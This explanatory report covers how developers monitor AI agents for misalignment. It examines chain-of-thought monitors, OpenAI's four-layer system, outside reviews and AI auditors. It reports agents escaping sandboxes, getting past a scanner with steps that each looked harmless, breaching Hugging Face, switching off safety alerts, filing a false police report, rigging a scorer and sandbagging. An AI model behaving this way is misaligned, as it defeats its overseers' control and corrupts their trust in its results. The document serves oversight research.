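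Two of these findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's earlier statements. In March, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning had sharply reduced controllability in a small model trained on mathematics, but the new finding is that it can increase controllability. The effect probably depends on the kind of training, and one small model is a poor guide to the largest ones. The finding about network design is also in some tension with the claim that design did not cause Astra's drop. Both can be true if the design changes that help silent reasoning had little effect in Astra's case, but outsiders can't check this.

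The study acknowledges that the proxies have limits. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can follow instructions about its wording may never use that skill to hide anything. In some tests, OpenAI found that models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. The proxies therefore measure a model's ability to defeat a monitor more than its actual behavior.

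Direct tests have a different weakness, which is that models increasingly notice them. Exame reports that OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. On one test they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in the sample of real Codex use. A model that suspects a test may write more carefully or more openly than usual, so it's hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the scores.

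GPT-6.2 Astra continued the trend. OpenAI found that it evaded reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, though monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks chain-of-thought monitoring has lost most of its value in the cases that matter most, or soon will. This view goes further than the evidence, which comes mainly from models that testers had told to evade. But developers can no longer assume that seeing the reasoning will help a monitor, so they should test each new pair of agent and monitor with and without it.

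## Layered monitoring of whole task histories inside OpenAI

OpenAI also runs monitors that read the reasoning of agents used by its own staff. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes an early version. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 read the actions and reasoning of each session after it ended and graded its alerts by severity. OpenAI compared these alerts with problems that employees had reported. This comparison can reveal problems the monitor missed, but only if a person noticed them.

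A monitor that reads a session only after it ends can't stop anything the agent does during it. This became a bigger problem when OpenAI built a model that could work alone for days.

### Harmless steps that add up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the limited internal use of this model. When a sandbox blocked it, the model often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

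One of the model's tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Although OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the model followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and opened the pull request. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later records cite it.

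In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to get those solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then got past the scanner with a series of steps that each looked acceptable. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that the steps were meant to get past the scanner.

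Most approval systems check whether the next action is allowed, so they can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a new price list private until Friday. On Tuesday the agent copies the list into a folder of test data. On Wednesday it moves the test data into the documentation folder, and on Thursday it publishes the documentation, as it does every week. A checker that sees only Thursday's command has no reason to refuse it. It would need to see the original instruction and all three steps to spot the violation.

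Weak evidence also accumulates over a run. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is working around a constraint, and that a certain kind of odd step is twice as common in those runs as in ordinary ones. A single odd step raises the probability of a problem from 0.1% to 0.2%, far too little to justify an alarm. Ten independent ones multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability to about 51%. (Steps in a real run aren't independent, so they would add less than this.)

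OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it grows. It looks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better.

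To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It gives no numbers, and some of its examples of low severity are debatable. In one, the model tried to get into other employees' machines without good reason, but failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. These actions did little harm largely because they failed, so the lack of harm is weak evidence of what the model would do next time.

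OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, thezvi objects that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". This is a fair objection to the new evaluations, because OpenAI built them from failures it had already seen. OpenAI says it also needs monitors that can intervene, because no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

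### One session and four layers

In July, agents escaped from their sandbox during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the test's solutions, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, notes that OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for these evaluations.

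OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the expanded monitoring system. The system now covers all use of Codex inside the company and most work by models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking. It also covers every evaluation and reinforcement learning run for any model that matches or exceeds GPT-6 Astra. Its four layers are numbered 0 to 3, and the later ones use more computation on fewer cases.

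In a hypothetical session, Astra is solving programming problems in an evaluation. Its environment should have no internet access, but partway through, the agent gets a file from an outside website.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which read the model's internal activity. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. It also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear for review, which helps it assess whether they recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. That assessment is still under way. If reviewers found three real problems in the sample in one week, the probes had probably cleared about 60, of which about 57 went unreviewed.

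At layer 1, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, its reasoning and its tool calls. According to NDTV Profit, the reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. In this session it finds the download and a line of reasoning noting that the agent isn't supposed to have a connection.

At layer 2, an investigating agent looks for an innocent explanation as well as a guilty one. It checks the purpose of the evaluation, since some evaluations may permit downloads. It can read all the available transcripts, reconstruct the order of events, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses security investigators to decide whether someone may need to intervene, and alignment investigators to look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

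Layer 3 compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, other system records and earlier incidents. This is useful because the agent's account of what it did may be wrong. For example, a network log can show a connection out of the environment that the agent's reasoning never mentions. If the security investigator confirms a problem, it alerts a person. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically.

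However, only the investigator reads the whole history. The layer 1 reviewer reads the recent part, with the context the agent had at the time. A violation spread over several days could look harmless in each part and never reach layer 2, which is the weakness that whole-trajectory monitoring was meant to fix. For frontier training and internal Codex work, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. More frequent checks would reduce the delay, but they wouldn't by themselves let the reviewer see more of the history.

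### Who gets woken up

Not all traffic goes through every layer, and an alert doesn't always reach a person straight away. The table combines the accounts from NDTV Profit and Diario TI.

| Traffic | Layers | Alerts to people |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | 1, 2 and 3 | At any hour |
| Internal Codex use | 1, 2 and 3 | Switched off |
| Evaluations | 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Working hours |
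| Other monitored internal work outside the sensitive group | 0, 1 and 2 | Working hours, directly from layer 2 |

When alerts are on, the most urgent ones usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from running alerts around the clock for all traffic.

Some invented rates show why this is hard to avoid. If each of four layers passes on 10% of the harmless sessions it receives, one harmless session in 10,000 causes an alert, so a million harmless sessions would produce 100 alerts. If each layer passes on 90% of the real problems it receives, only about 66% of them cause an alert.

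The gap in the Codex row is concerning because, in the October incidents described earlier, coding agents inside OpenAI weakened the systems meant to watch them. OpenAI says it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation" for this, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). The company is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, so that the system depends less on someone being awake to respond.

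When the monitoring flags a run during training, OpenAI keeps that run in the training data with the reward it had already earned, because Baker and colleagues found that penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it. The drawback is that a run that cheated successfully still counts as a success unless someone repairs the task. The monitoring runs in parallel, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

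OpenAI has adapted the system for customers who use its most capable models with tools. The external version can pause a conversation, but it doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. A flag in this version means only that someone should look at what the agent did, as OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains. Customers should still require human approval for consequential actions.

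### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the Hugging Face agents with its current monitors running to see whether the expanded system would have helped in July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop the agents before they accessed any external service.

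The replay shows that the monitors recognise this behaviour if they are running. It is worth repeating whenever OpenAI changes them, since a monitor that no longer caught the incident would have got worse. The replay is much weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident. OpenAI expanded the system in response to this one, and may have fitted the monitors to the behaviour they were tested on. Other agents may also misbehave in ways that leave different traces.

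Replaying one incident also doesn't measure the monitors' false-positive rate. A monitor that flagged every evaluation would have caught the escape too, so judging the alert requires knowing how many ordinary evaluations the same monitors flag at the same settings.

OpenAI's monitors were off during the July escape. A replay with the monitors as they were in July would show how much of the improvement comes from better monitors and how much from switching them on. The 30-hour margin also assumes that people respond promptly. Alerts from evaluations currently go out only in working hours, so one triggered on a Friday evening might not reach anyone until Monday, and the work would continue unless the system paused it automatically.

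In the July test, OpenAI ran the model again, which could show what happened when a safeguard intervened, but the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour. In the October test, the monitors judged a fixed recording that was certain to contain the misbehaviour, but the recorded agents couldn't respond to being interrupted.

The September case is better evidence because the monitors caught the escape live. A model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days to strengthen their containment. Still, this is a single success, in the one kind of traffic where alerts go out at any hour. It also doesn't show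 how many escapes the monitors missed.

OpenAI also tests its monitors on other recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more problems than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had tuned the prompt for Sol. It published no detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Sol monitors caught most of the problems or only a few.

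### The outside review

Two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, tested the monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. They found that about a tenth of the Codex traffic meant for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July, and that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitor.

The arrangement was unusually open but still quite restricted. Each organisation sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some of the technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The researchers couldn't disclose what was removed, and they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes. METR first reported in its notice that OpenAI had fixed all the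 vulnerabilities affecting its live safeguards. METR corrected this on 29 October, and OpenAI now says one fix is still in progress.

This review doesn't contradict the replay, because it examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July. But it shows that a company can believe it is monitoring traffic when nobody is checking it, which a replay can't reveal.

In a later proposal, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) want independent evaluators to test several claims separately, including that a developer's monitors cover all internal uses of its agents, that they would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The METR and Redwood finding concerns coverage, and the Hugging Face replay concerns detection. The third claim is the hardest to test when a developer builds its monitors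 from its own models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

OpenAI uses monitoring alongside sandboxes, better-aligned models and safeguards that block actions, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The other measures are important because even a 15-minute alert comes after the agent has acted.

### Anthropic's monitoring after the fact

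Anthropic reviews its employees' use of agents later still, after the work is done. Its August 2026 risk report, which Diario TI (2026) compares with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's accounts, describes an automated system that reads the transcripts. The monitors are weaker than the models they check. A separate monitor searches training data for reward hacking, and Anthropic says it does not train its models against that monitor.

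Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use takes place where it has monitoring, but it gives no percentages. It reviews only a 0.2% sample of some other traffic. At that rate, if the same problem occurred in 100 sessions, the sample would have an 18% chance of including at least one of them. The incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations were in the traffic that Anthropic samples this way.

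Late review can leave a serious act undiscovered for months. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not detect it until 28 September, 72 days later. OpenAI's alerts are much faster where they are switched on. But its internal Codex traffic has no alerts to staff, so for that traffic the two companies' practices are closer than the 15-minute figure suggests.

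METR has tested Anthropic's monitoring too. In a three-week exercise in March, METR researcher David Rein found that a bug had left calls to subagents unreviewed. Anthropic fixed it within a day. He also found that very basic attempts at manipulation could fool the monitors. In October METR reviewed the August risk report and agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the safeguards. It also criticised human reviews that came days late.

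METR adds evidence to the dispute over whether monitors should read reasoning. In an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it couldn't see the chain of thought and about 1% when it could. This is a much larger drop than in AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra. But it comes from one incident, and the same justification may have run through most of the actions, so the monitor may have repeated a single mistake. Even so, the gap matters for companies that rely heavily on monitors that read reasoning.

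Even an accurate alarm may not mean that an agent is deliberately misbehaving. Google DeepMind had a prototype review about a million tasks by coding agents and reports that most flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeager behaviour. This is another reason to have an investigator check the first flag before anyone is phoned at night.

### AI agents as auditors

When an alarm uncovers something serious, someone has to investigate. METR independently investigated the Hugging Face incident and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The agents' unsanctioned message board had left another 1.2 million file fragments. People could not read all this in a reasonable time, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent about $400,000 on API credits, or roughly $300 per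 transcript.

METR warned that its auditors were often unreliable and may have made errors that nobody caught. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also acknowledged that its method gave no protection against auditors that deceived it. Auditors investigating a run afterwards can therefore be persuaded, as a monitor can during the run, and a misleading summary could shape what the public learns about an incident.

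Hall and Thompson measured how accurate such auditors are. They used MALT, a set of agent transcripts from METR's benchmarks in which people had labelled misbehaviour, and compared older auditors with newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the false-positive rate held at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one clear case, OpenAI's o3 altered a scorer so that every submission would pass, and explained this in its reasoning. Every auditor caught it. (Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs at all.)

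These results are encouraging, but the sandbagging is partly artificial. Researchers typically produced it by telling a model to underperform and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning. The transcripts also come from benchmark tasks, which are probably much easier to follow than a message board shared by a swarm of agents. To get closer to ordinary conditions, Hall and Thompson added a second dataset, which covers risky behaviour in work for real users.

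They conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case, because the false alarms multiply, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. These two conclusions are compatible. If an auditor has recall r and false-positive rate f, and flags a share q of all transcripts, the true share of bad ones is

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

If an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 6.5% of transcripts, the estimated share of bad transcripts, p, is 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%. This estimate is correct even though only about a quarter of the flags are right and a fifth of the bad transcripts go unflagged. But when misbehaviour is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate greatly. If the rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same share of flagged transcripts would give an estimate of only 0.7%.

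This matters because OpenAI uses monitoring during training and deployment as one measure of a model's alignment, according to its *How we measure alignment* (2026). If a new model hides its misbehaviour better, r falls, and using the old value gives too low an estimate of misbehaviour. Astra's lower number of flags presents the same difficulty. To correct for this, people would have to check a fresh sample of transcripts for each model, including some that the auditor had passed.

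Hall and Thompson have also begun studying whether a model judges another model from the same company fairly. This question had already come up in METR's investigation, because GPT-5.6 Sol was auditing agents that also came from OpenAI.
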